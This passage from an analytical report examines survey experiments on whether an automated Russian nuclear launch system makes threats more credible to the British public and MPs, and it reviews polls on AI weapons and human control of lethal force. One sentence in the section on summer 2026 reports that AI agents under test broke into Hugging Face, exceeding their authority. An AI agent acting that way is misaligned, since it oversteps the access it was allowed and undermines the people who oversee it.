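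The measure of credibility was participants' estimate of the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. The measure of effectiveness was how far they supported or opposed, on a seven-point scale, Britain joining its allies in using the missiles or aircraft. Participants also estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the red line.

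### The public in 2023 and 2024

The first survey had 800 participants, recruited in September 2023 through the online platform Prolific, with quotas to match the British census on sex, age and ethnicity. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russia carrying out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. If the two versions had the same effect, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. Those who read about the automated system also put the chance of accidental use more than 13 points higher.

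Automation also made people less willing to cross the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz highlight the most dramatic result, that 20 percent "strongly opposed" using missiles or aircraft with automation, compared with 10.9 percent without it. Overall support for using force differed by only about five points, between 42 and 47 percent. With around 400 people in each group, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in six. The full seven-point scale does show a statistically significant shift, but much of it seems to come from people who were not in favour of fighting anyway and became more firmly against it.

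The predicted drawbacks for Putin did not appear. Participants who read about the automated system did not feel significantly more threatened by Russia, and they were not significantly more supportive of military spending or of keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. The researchers attributed this partly to ceiling and floor effects, because an explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed people so much, and left so few in favour of disarmament, that automation could not change their answers much.

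The main results held after controlling for hawkishness, party, education and gender. The researchers found no consistent differences in how people responded based on their hawkishness, their support for NATO or for aid to Ukraine, or how much they thought they knew about international relations or artificial intelligence.

In February 2024, the researchers repeated the survey with about 1,060 people and softer wording. They removed the sentence about a computer making the final decision, because a real system might well include an override, and they removed the matching sentence about Putin. Automation still made the threat more credible and raised the perceived risk of accidents. It no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the red line, although the difference was in the predicted direction.

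A nonsignificant result doesn't prove there was no effect, but the second sample was larger than the first, so a shift of any given size should have been easier to detect. When nobody told them otherwise, participants may have assumed that Putin could still step in. Overall, the public consistently thought an automated threat more dangerous but was only sometimes more willing to give in to it.

### Members of Parliament

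In October 2024, the polling company YouGov put the softer wording to 117 MPs. About 67 percent were Labour members, compared with 61 percent of the House of Commons, and 18 percent were Conservatives, close to the true share. Splitting so few MPs into two groups would have produced very imprecise estimates, so each MP read the vague warning and then both explicit threats in random order. Comparing each MP's own responses removes the effect of the large differences of opinion between MPs.

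Earlier research suggested that MPs would react much as the public had. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public. The effects were in the same direction in more than 98 percent of the pairs and did not differ in size in almost 90 percent.

| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
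| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation added almost nothing to the threat's credibility (0.56 points) and very little to the fear of accidents (1.61 points), and neither change was statistically significant. These are the researchers' estimates, which differ slightly from what the table's averages give, presumably because some MPs skipped a question. Yet MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated (p ≈ .02). A difference at least this large would appear about one time in fifty if automation had no effect.

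A nine-point change among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people. The margin of error, calculated from the p-value, is between seven and eight points either way, so the true figure among all MPs could be anywhere from about 1 to about 17 points. On the seven-point scale, the average MP moved by only 0.18 of a step, equivalent to roughly one in six moving one step and the rest not moving. In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects in their surveys "meaningful but modest" and add that large percentages of MPs and of the public did not change their views.

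Repeating the questions could have distorted the answers. An MP who sees the same story three times, with only the threat changed, can probably guess what the researchers hope to find and may answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, who varied how much they told participants about an experiment's purpose and found that it made little difference. Demand effects also explain this particular pattern poorly, since an MP who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have raised the estimate of credibility as well.

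The opposite worry seems more serious. Somebody who has just written 40 percent may write it again to look consistent or to avoid the effort of coming up with a new number. This would hide real changes in credibility and accident risk. But it would also hide changes in support for using force, and that support did change, so this tendency can't fully explain the results either.

### Hints, explicit threats and automated threats

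Comparing responses to the vague warning and an explicit nuclear threat shows how much Putin gains by naming nuclear weapons, apart from any effect of automation. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon (a chance above 50 percent) if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. People also became less willing to give Estonia military help that would not have crossed Putin's line.

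The explicit threats made the public feel more threatened by Russia, raised its willingness to increase defence spending "significantly", and lowered its support for nuclear disarmament. Moving from a hint to an explicit threat therefore hardens British opinion against Putin, but automating an explicit threat seems to harden it no further. Leaders usually prefer hints, though, so the relevant comparison in practice may be between an automated threat and a hint. An automated threat puts more pressure on the target than a hint does, but it also provokes more hostility.

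Among MPs, the share of the extra pressure that comes from automation depends on the measure. The automated threat made MPs 13.3 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line than the vague warning did, and about nine of those points, or two thirds, separate the automated threat from the non-automated one. On the seven-point scale, opposition rose by 0.56, but making the threat explicit accounted for 0.39 of that, and automation added only about a third. The count of supporters is sensitive to MPs who were close to neutral, because a small shift moves them across the boundary, but it misses shifts from strong to mild support. The scale uses more of the information, and on the scale, making the nuclear threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it.

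Automation does not explain everything in these comparisons, and the vague warning has two weaknesses. It always came first, so participants who read the explicit threat were reacting partly to the escalation in the story. Putin's warning in the British surveys was also very vague, containing only a remark about radar, whereas Americans who read President Smith's warning about "all military options" understood the hint. The British comparison may therefore exaggerate the difference between an explicit nuclear threat and the veiled ones that leaders usually make.

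A few weeks after the MPs answered the survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's irresponsible nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. The MPs' answers suggest that such rhetoric has some effect on legislators, but Starmer was not entirely wrong, because the average MP still leaned towards using force in every version of the scenario.

### Why anyone would give way

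In the earlier model, if the harm C and the stake V stay the same, automation makes NATO more willing to give way only if it raises p, the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line, by more than it raises q, the chance if NATO does not. Participants estimated both p and q, so we can check whether automation widened the gap between them. The subtraction below is a rough calculation from the published averages, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not make this comparison.

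In the 2023 survey, p rose by 12.3 points and q by more than 13, so the gap narrowed by about a point. For MPs, the gap was 38.5 − 26.3 = 12.2 points when the threat was not automated and 39.1 − 28.2 = 10.9 points when it was. Both changes are too small to need explaining, but the gap did not widen in either survey, so on this reckoning automation gave nobody a new reason to yield. The 2024 survey of the public, in which willingness to cross the line did not clearly change, roughly fits the model, but the results of the other two surveys still need explaining.

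The averages may hide opposite reactions among participants. Suppose half think the computer will do exactly what Putin says, so their p rises by 25 points and their q stays the same. The other half think it is unreliable and might fire at any time, so their q rises by 26 points and their p stays the same. The average gap narrows by half a point, but the first half now have a much stronger reason to back down. If most of the other half were going to support fighting anyway, overall opposition would rise. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could calculate each participant's gap and check whether the people whose gap widened were the ones who changed their minds.

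A simpler explanation for the public's responses is that many people may never have thought about q when deciding whether to fight. They may instead have considered what would happen if NATO attacked, found it more frightening with a computer in charge, and treated holding back as the safe choice, even though they had said that the computer might fire regardless. A mediation analysis gives some support to this. The researchers estimated how much automation raised people's belief in the threat, and how strongly people with a firmer belief in it opposed crossing the line. From these estimates, they calculated that credibility accounted for a little over a quarter of the total effect in the 2023 survey.

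Almost three quarters of the effect therefore comes from something else, and even the remaining quarter is uncertain. The experiment randomized which threat participants read, but not how credible they found it. People who already dislike the idea of fighting for Estonia may give a high estimate of the danger because that justifies their view, and the analysis would then treat the view as a result of the estimate. The article contains no equivalent analysis for fear of accidents, so it is unclear how much of the effect that fear explains.

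Fear of accidents could also have worked through plain risk aversion. The surveys undermine the more logical version of this idea, in which the target backs down to escape the risk of an accident, because participants said the risk existed even while NATO was holding back, and was higher with the computer than with Putin. They may have hoped he would turn the system off after the crisis, but the researchers did not ask.

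None of this explains the MPs' responses, because their estimates of p and q barely changed. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is the explanation. An MP might give a best guess of about 39 percent for both threats but be much less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. The researchers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is better to believe in God because the loss from believing is finite and the loss from wrongly not believing might be infinite. Similarly, backing down over Estonia would be a finite loss, while nuclear war might be an infinite one.

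Being less sure of a probability doesn't by itself change the expected loss. Suppose one MP is certain that the chance of nuclear use is 39 percent, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 9 percent or 69 percent. The overall chance is the same for both, so under the model they would make the same choice. Uncertainty matters only if MPs dislike unknown odds for their own sake, as many people do. This tendency, which economists call ambiguity aversion, could easily account for a shift as small as nine points.

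Pascal's wager is the wrong comparison because it works only if one option avoids the terrible outcome, and MPs did not think backing down would. They put the chance of accidental nuclear use at more than a quarter even if NATO stayed behind the line, whether or not the threat was automated. Crossing the line was 12 points riskier than not crossing it under the ordinary threat too, so anyone who treats nuclear war as infinitely bad should already have backed down in that case, but the average MP did not. Uncertainty about the computer applies to both choices, because an MP who can't tell whether it would fire when provoked also can't tell whether it would fire when left alone.

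Their other explanation is that an automated threat offers an excuse. An MP who votes to abandon Estonia might find it easier to tell constituents that no one could have foreseen a computer with nuclear weapons than that Putin had made the kind of threat he always makes. In the model, this excuse lowers V, the loss from yielding. With the MPs' average estimates, a fall of about 11 percent in V would make up for the narrower gap between p and q, and anything more would push MPs towards backing down.

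The excuse explanation fits politicians better than it fits the public, which has nobody to make excuses to. But the excuse works only if voters accept it, and the 2024 survey did not find voters clearly more willing to back down when the threat was automated. MPs were also answering a pollster and did not have to defend their answers to anyone. They may have answered as they would have voted, but no one asked them how they expected the public to react or how sure they were of their estimates. Without those answers, it is impossible to choose between the two explanations.

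MPs may also have thought the harm C would be greater under the automated threat. Both threats were to launch at least one nuclear weapon, and an MP might reasonably expect a human to stop after one and a computer to keep going. If so, a C about 12 percent greater would cancel out the narrower gap. This explanation is speculative, as are the others, but it would be easy to test by asking how many weapons people expected Russia to use.

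The effect on MPs might be a fluke. The experiment measured three outcomes and found an effect on one. If automation had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one result as strong as p = .02 in three independent tests would be about 6 percent. That is too low to dismiss the finding, especially since the public's responses shifted in the same direction in both surveys, but high enough that a second sample of MPs would be more useful than further theorising about the first.

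### Why MPs worried less about accidents

Automation raised the public's estimate of the likelihood of accidental use by more than 13 points in 2023, and also raised it in 2024 under the softer wording. It raised the MPs' estimate by less than two points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers have more faith than the public in the testing a state would do before switching such a system on. They conclude that leaders "may be marginally less hesitant to adopt these kinds of systems than some believe".

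That may be right, but a small difference is weak evidence for it. Nobody asked the MPs about testing. If knowing more about artificial intelligence made people calmer, one would expect the public's answers to vary consistently with self-assessed knowledge of it, but they did not. Even an MP who understood testing might not be reassured, because no test can reproduce a real nuclear crisis.

The survey design may also explain why MPs and the public answered differently. Every MP estimated the accident risk for both threats and may have been reluctant to give very different numbers. Each member of the public gave an estimate for only one of the explicit threats, so they had no earlier answer about the other to match. The wording is a less likely cause, because the public in 2024 read the same soft version as the MPs and still saw a higher risk of accidents with automation.

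The MPs also saw a high risk of accidents without an automated system. On average, they thought there was a 26 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did nothing. If they meant this literally, they thought so poorly of the Russian chain of command that automation could hardly have lowered their opinion. They probably did not mean it quite literally, since people who have no good way to estimate the chance of a rare event often choose a number that sounds cautious. If MPs had believed their own figures, then in the model an MP with average estimates who still wanted to fight would be valuing the stake in Estonia at more than a tenth of the harm of a nuclear strike.

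The same caution applies to the credibility figures. A majority of the public thought Putin would carry out an explicit threat, whereas the average MP put the chance at about 39 percent. The researchers think MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better and believe in it more, though they concede that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. An MP who trusts deterrence expects fear of retaliation to restrain Putin, and so should see a computer, which feels no such fear, as more dangerous. MPs didn't see it that way. They may have doubted that Putin would give up control, despite the intelligence agencies' confirmation. The August 2026 article leans towards this reading and takes the MPs' answers as a sign that a state would have real difficulty making such threats believable.

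### From a frightened target to a reluctant adopter

The 2023 results led Schwartz and Horowitz to suggest that people who fear accidents would be less willing to see such systems adopted. None of the three surveys tested this, because none included a question about whether Britain should have one. The inference depends on people judging their own government's system as harshly as Putin's, which they may not do. Someone who expects a Russian computer to malfunction might trust a British one, or might accept the danger in return for a stronger deterrent. Or they might fear a system on their own soil more, because it would make Britain a target.

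Even if the fear carried over, it might not lead people to reject automated systems. A Briton who thinks such a system is 13 points more likely to cause an accident, and 12 points more likely to fire if an enemy crosses the line, has a reason to reject it and a reason to want it. Which reason matters more depends on how much they think the threat achieves, and the surveys of the public gave mixed answers on that. The MPs' responses cast further doubt on the inference, because if their lack of concern is genuine, fear of accidents would least restrain the people closest to power.

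The results may also depend on the choice of crisis. Putin's threat over Estonia was hard to make credible in some ways, because Estonia belongs to NATO, nuclear-armed Britain has promised to defend it, and Putin has made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But the threat was also easier to believe because Russia built a semi-automated system during the Cold War and its losses in Ukraine have shown how much it will endure to get what it wants. The researchers think these considerations roughly balance. They may be right, but a single scenario can't test this, and a threat by a different state over different territory might have produced larger effects or none.

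The surveys also cover only one target country, Britain. People in Poland, Germany or Estonia itself would have different stakes, and they have no nuclear weapons of their own. The surveys don't cover the long periods between crises either. An automated system that frightens people in the first days of an invasion might stop worrying most of them after a few years, as existing nuclear arsenals have, or it might become a lasting grievance that pushes other countries to rearm.

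Participants were also told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which is better information than a real government would probably have. The researchers chose this deliberately, to compare strong versions of both threats, and they leave the effect of doubt to future work. But in the August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that their survey results suggest a "reasonable non-zero probability" of automation might be enough to make states consider backing down. The surveys can't show that, because every participant who read about automation was told it was certain.

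Doubt about whether the system is on might weaken its effect. As a crude estimate, if a person's belief in the threat rises in proportion to the chance that the system is on, a 12.3-point effect under certainty falls to about 6 points when the chance is one in two, and to about 1 point when it is one in ten. People might not respond proportionately, however. A one-in-ten chance that a computer controls Russia's nuclear weapons could be enough to frighten them, or they could dismiss the claim as another of Putin's bluffs and not react at all.

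## Polls and expert surveys on handing lethal decisions to machines

No pollster appears to have asked people whether their own government should automate nuclear launch, so Schwartz and Horowitz's suspicion that fear of accidents would lower support for adoption remains untested. Pollsters have asked about AI weapons, AI in ordinary combat and the president's power to order a nuclear strike, but the answers give only indirect evidence of opinion on automated launch.

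The closest thing to a poll question about adopting automated nuclear launch comes from an advocacy group, the Heartland Institute. Its *41% of young voters support giving artificial intelligence sweeping government powers* (2025) reports a survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, which ended on 2 November 2025. According to Beliefnet, a religion website, 35 percent of them supported giving an advanced AI system control of all of the world's largest militaries. Taken literally, that would give the system control of most of the world's nuclear weapons.

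The respondents probably did not mean it literally. Four months later another pollster found that only 24 percent of Americans born between 1997 and 2008, and 27 percent of those born between 1981 and 1996, supported letting the military use AI even to select targets. Some of the gap may come from the samples, because one poll covered likely voters and the other all adults. Some people may also have supported putting every army under one machine because it sounds a little like a plan for ending war. The Heartland Institute called its own results "shocking", so it had some interest in a striking number.

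### What Americans say about machines and killing

Four better surveys asked about weapons more directly. In September 2025 Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll on whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* gives the results in more detail. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a survey the polling firm ran in February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for which the same firm did the fieldwork. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the only one of the three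 2026 polls that reached people by dialling random telephone numbers.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | What people judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 2025 | US adults | The US developing autonomous weapons that use AI | 39% | 48% |
| Morning Consult | 25 February 2026 | 1,976 | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March 2026 | 2,200 | AI weapons ever deciding alone to kill in war | 29% | 57% |
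| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

The 62 percent combines the 49 percent who wanted to research the weapons but not deploy them and the 13 percent who opposed even research. Support is lowest where the question mentions deployment. It is higher for developing weapons and for selecting targets, which could still leave the decision to fire with a person. An automated launch system most resembles the second and third rows, so one might expect between a fifth and a third of Americans to accept one, though the figure is probably lower for nuclear weapons.

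Majorities are larger when the question is about principle. In the February survey, 79 percent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. In the March survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 73 percent wanted to require a human operator's approval.

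These figures probably overstate how firm people's views are. People readily agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and the March survey presented the statement about human judgment immediately before asking whether AI weapons should ever decide alone to kill. Even so, 29 percent said they should. Since 75 percent agreed with the statement about human judgment, at least 4 percent of the sample must have given both answers.

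Both surveys also took place during a public quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon had barred the use of a model made by Anthropic, which had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons (Rocco 2026, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). The quarrel may have pushed some people towards their party's side, though in February 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

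Respondents' lack of knowledge is a problem for all of these polls. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which only 8 percent of Americans had heard a lot about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran. People who have heard so little about AI in a war their country has just fought are unlikely to have settled opinions about nuclear command and control.

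### Nine countries and six uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and in each group the AI's role ranged from advising to acting alone. The table gives average ratings in four of the countries.

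| Use of AI | Britain | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
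| A defence system destroying enemy units with no human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |

The last item is the closest to an automated launch system, and it ranked last in all nine countries. But its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. British ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.94, compared with 2.0 if they had been spread evenly across the seven possible ratings. Participants could also say they were unable to judge, and 233 of the 1,000 Britons did.

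The same people strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with average ratings of 6.13 out of 7 in Britain, 6.17 in Germany, 6.12 in France and 6.14 in Italy. Many of them must have endorsed this rule and then given a middling or favourable rating to a machine that breaks it. Perhaps they saw a battlefield defence system as a special case, or perhaps the rule sounds better in the abstract. Some of the 79 percent of Americans who want a human to make every lethal decision might therefore not object to a particular system if a government told them it was necessary.

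Jungherr and colleagues compared three explanations of support for military AI: people's views of AI in general, their views on whether machines should be allowed to kill, and their views of military force. Views of AI in general predicted support best. On the average of all six uses, each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 of a point more support, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted support (−0.01). It was a stronger predictor for the fully autonomous system alone, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong.

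That would make attitudes to chatbots a rough guide to attitudes to military machines, and attitudes to AI are getting worse. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans in Quinnipiac's polls who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, while the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. If the link holds over time, support for military AI should have fallen. But the Ipsos survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether people who become disillusioned with AI also turn against AI weapons.

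### Does fear of the machine lower support?

Jungherr and colleagues unexpectedly found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI (0.10 of a point for each point of perceived risk). This is the result that matters most for Schwartz and Horowitz's suspicion. The link was also positive for the fully autonomous system. Two of the four statements used to measure perceived risk were that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions and that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. If fear of losing control reliably turned people against such systems, the link should have been negative.

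Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may conclude that their country can't risk being without it, or they may think that AI matters, for good and ill. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. None of the statements about AI's risks or benefits was reverse-worded, so a habit of agreeing would make the answers to both look related to the answers to everything else. It would also help explain why people with more confidence in the international order supported military AI more, which also surprised the researchers.

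The survey also measured general fears, and two of its four statements about risk concerned unemployment and voter manipulation. A fear that a weapon will hit the wrong target is narrower and seems to have a different effect. In an experiment, researchers gave 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate. They tested whether people dislike autonomous weapons because the weapons cause accidents, because nobody can be held responsible for their mistakes, or because being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Support depended significantly on how error-prone people believed the weapons were compared with human-controlled ones, while the evidence about dignity was weaker.

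This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers assigned the stories at random. It supports Schwartz and Horowitz's suspicion, but it also suggests that the opposition could easily weaken. If people object to a machine because they think it makes more mistakes than a human, they may stop objecting if they are persuaded that it makes fewer. In the Morning Consult survey, 75 percent said that AI was not "yet" reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, so they might change their minds. A government that wanted an automated launch system would claim that it was reliable, and the public would have no way to check.

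Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that most such experiments use American participants and that many describe "terrorist" targets, which may also raise approval. In a nuclear exchange, the target could instead be a British or American city.

Reliability might not be enough to make people trust a machine alone, either. Quinnipiac asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 percent would rely on the tool alone, 14 percent on a human alone, and 81 percent wanted both. A second opinion on a scan is little burden to a patient, but it would use up time for a president who may have less than ten minutes to decide. Still, if people want a human to check a machine they have just been told is more accurate, they want something more than accuracy.

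### What happens if rivals build first

The Gallup poll has the best evidence on how a rival's decision affects support. Vigers and Lall report that 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations were developing the weapons first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent were opposed.

Brookings (2018) had already found in an online survey of 2,000 American adults that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. *Adopting AI* (2023), which used American surveys from 2018 and 2020, found that average support for autonomous weapons was 2.03 in general and 2.31 in a scenario with severe circumstances, perhaps because people then saw the weapons as necessary.

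If two rival countries had publics that thought like the Americans in the Gallup poll, and governments that followed the more popular view, neither would build the weapons while the other had none. If one built them anyway, opinion in the other would shift and it would build them too. Neither public would then want to give them up alone. Both situations are stable, but a belief that the rival was building the weapons, whether true or false, would be enough to move the countries from the first to the second.

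Any estimate of how strong the belief has to be is guesswork. If net support rises linearly with the perceived chance that a rival has started, from −9 at no chance to +21 at certainty, it reaches zero at 9/30, or 30 percent. The real figure might be lower or higher, because people who heard the first question did not assume the chance was zero. In the same survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Many of the 39 percent may already have been assuming that rivals had begun.

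The Gallup answers offer some reassurance, because they suggest that voters would tolerate an agreement not to build the weapons, rather than always pressing to abandon it, as long as they were confident that the other side was keeping it. That confidence would be hard to get for an automated launch system, which outsiders can't inspect. If Putin announced one to frighten NATO, he could give advocates of such systems in Washington or London their best argument.

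But the case for automating because a rival has is weaker for nuclear launch than for drones. Autonomous drones may beat drones that wait for a human, so a country has a military reason to build them if its rival does. A Russian automated launch system would not make British submarines easier to find, and Britain could still retaliate by human decision. Automating launch makes more sense for a country that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Government advisers should draw this distinction even if the public does not.

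Developing a weapon is also a smaller step than deploying it. In the Morning Consult survey, 71 percent agreed that the United States should research AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. Only 21 percent supported deployment. The Gallup question was about development, so the extra 14 points of support may come from people who want their country to be ready but don't want the weapons deployed.

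Support for the AI race also varies by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. In the Morning Consult survey, 48 percent of Republicans said the country must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, while 34 percent would ban them as too dangerous and unethical.

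### Before and after the summer of 2026

Every survey about weapons described so far took place before July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation group METR. Agents exceeding their authority are fairly close to what people fear in an automated launch system, so these results may already be out of date.

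Later polls suggest strong concern about AI, but they cover AI in general. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,559 American citizens from 25 to 27 July, and 73 percent did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, while 11 percent did. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026), published at the end of October, reports that half of Americans called AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests.

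It is hard to say how much of this is new, because few of the questions were asked in the same form before the summer. One that was is Quinnipiac's question about AI's effect on people's daily lives. In March, 55 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good, and in September 53 percent did, a difference within the margin of error of more than three points. Opinion on weapons might still have changed, and repeating the spring questions about lethal force would show whether it has.

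CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. These results look like the Gallup pattern again, after a summer of bad news about AI.

Quinnipiac University's second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after the first in March, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents (33 percent).

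### The human alternative

If a country rejects an automated launch system, a person must decide whether to launch. In the United States that person is the president alone, an arrangement many Americans also dislike. El Baz reports in *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* that 61 percent were uneasy with it in a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation. In a June 2025 UMass Amherst survey, only 32 percent thought the president should keep sole authority.

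Distrust of the president does not seem to make people favor machines, even though a machine would not act out of anger or to win an election. In February 2026, 92 percent of Democrats had little or no trust in Donald Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, compared with 20 percent of Republicans, according to AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026). If people saw machines as a substitute for an untrustworthy president, Democrats should have been more supportive of them. But a month later, only 20 percent of Democrats supported letting the military use AI to select targets, compared with 56 percent of Republicans.

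The most likely reason is that the machine would belong to the president's own military. Someone who does not trust Trump with the launch codes has no reason to trust a computer that he has ordered the Pentagon to switch on. An automated system could launch without the president, but it would not stop him from ordering a launch himself.

People seem to want more humans involved in the decision. In early 2019 the Program for Public Consultation (2019), at the University of Maryland, had voters read a briefing and weigh arguments in an online policymaking simulation before they chose. The Daily Beast's *Americans Say President Shouldn’t Launch Nuclear Strike Without Congressional War Declaration* reports that two thirds of the 2,264 participants, including nearly six in ten Republicans, wanted to require Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first. More than 80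 percent also wanted the country to keep a retaliatory force strong enough to deter an attack.

The two answers are consistent, because the bill that participants considered left the response to a nuclear attack in the president's hands. They suggest that public support for an automated system would depend heavily on its purpose. A public that wants retaliation assured might tolerate something like Perimeter. Putin's system in the Estonian scenario would use nuclear weapons first. Americans want an extra human decision before first use, and his system would remove the existing one.

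Crises may change these views. The UMass Amherst survey ran from 9 to 23 June 2025, while Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. Over that period, support for the president's sole authority fell by 10 points among people with military training. In *Adopting AI*, severe circumstances raised support for autonomous weapons. Danger seems to make people want stronger weapons and also more checks on whoever controls them. An automated launch system offers a stronger weapon but removes those checks, so polls taken in calm periods are a poor guide to how people would react to one in a crisis.

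### How opinion reaches the people who decide

Public opinion matters for adoption only if officials notice it. An experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States suggests that they do. Participants read about fictional crises involving a possible American or British nuclear strike after an Iranian chemical attack, nuclear retaliation against North Korea, and a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan. The researchers varied public support for the strikes. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support made participants significantly more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. It also affected whether they thought their leaders would order a strike.

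Fear of accidents can therefore also influence policy through public opinion. Automation barely raised the MPs' own fear of accidents, but an MP who thinks the machine is safe may still hesitate if constituents disagree. British constituents would probably make their objections clear, since Britain was the only one of the nine countries in the Ipsos survey where the average rating of the fully autonomous system was unfavourable.

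Public opinion might not reach MPs, however. Participants in the experiment learned what the public thought, but outside the experiment MPs would need a poll that nobody has taken on a subject that few people have considered. Nuclear command and control is also secret, so a government could automate part of it before voters had an opinion. And the experiment was about whether to use nuclear weapons in a particular crisis. A legislator might follow the public on that and still regard launch software as a technical matter for the armed forces.

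The same experiment found that favourable public opinion made a third country's nuclear threats more credible to the participants. If the same holds for automation, British officials would be more likely to believe that Putin had switched on an automated system if a poll showed that Russians supported it, and more likely to suspect a bluff if a poll showed that Russians feared it. Such polls would be hard to interpret, because people in an autocracy may not tell pollsters what they think about their leader's nuclear weapons.

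## Simulated decisions: reliance on machines and the wish to automate

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want a human to make the final decision to use lethal force, but their answers have no consequences for them. In a simulated crisis, people have to act under time pressure, with advice from a machine, or while an enemy threatens to cut them off from their own missiles. Some of them then let machines make decisions that most people in polls want humans to make. A simulation can't reproduce the fear of a real nuclear war, so it matters what its participants had at stake and whether they resembled anyone who might face such a decision.

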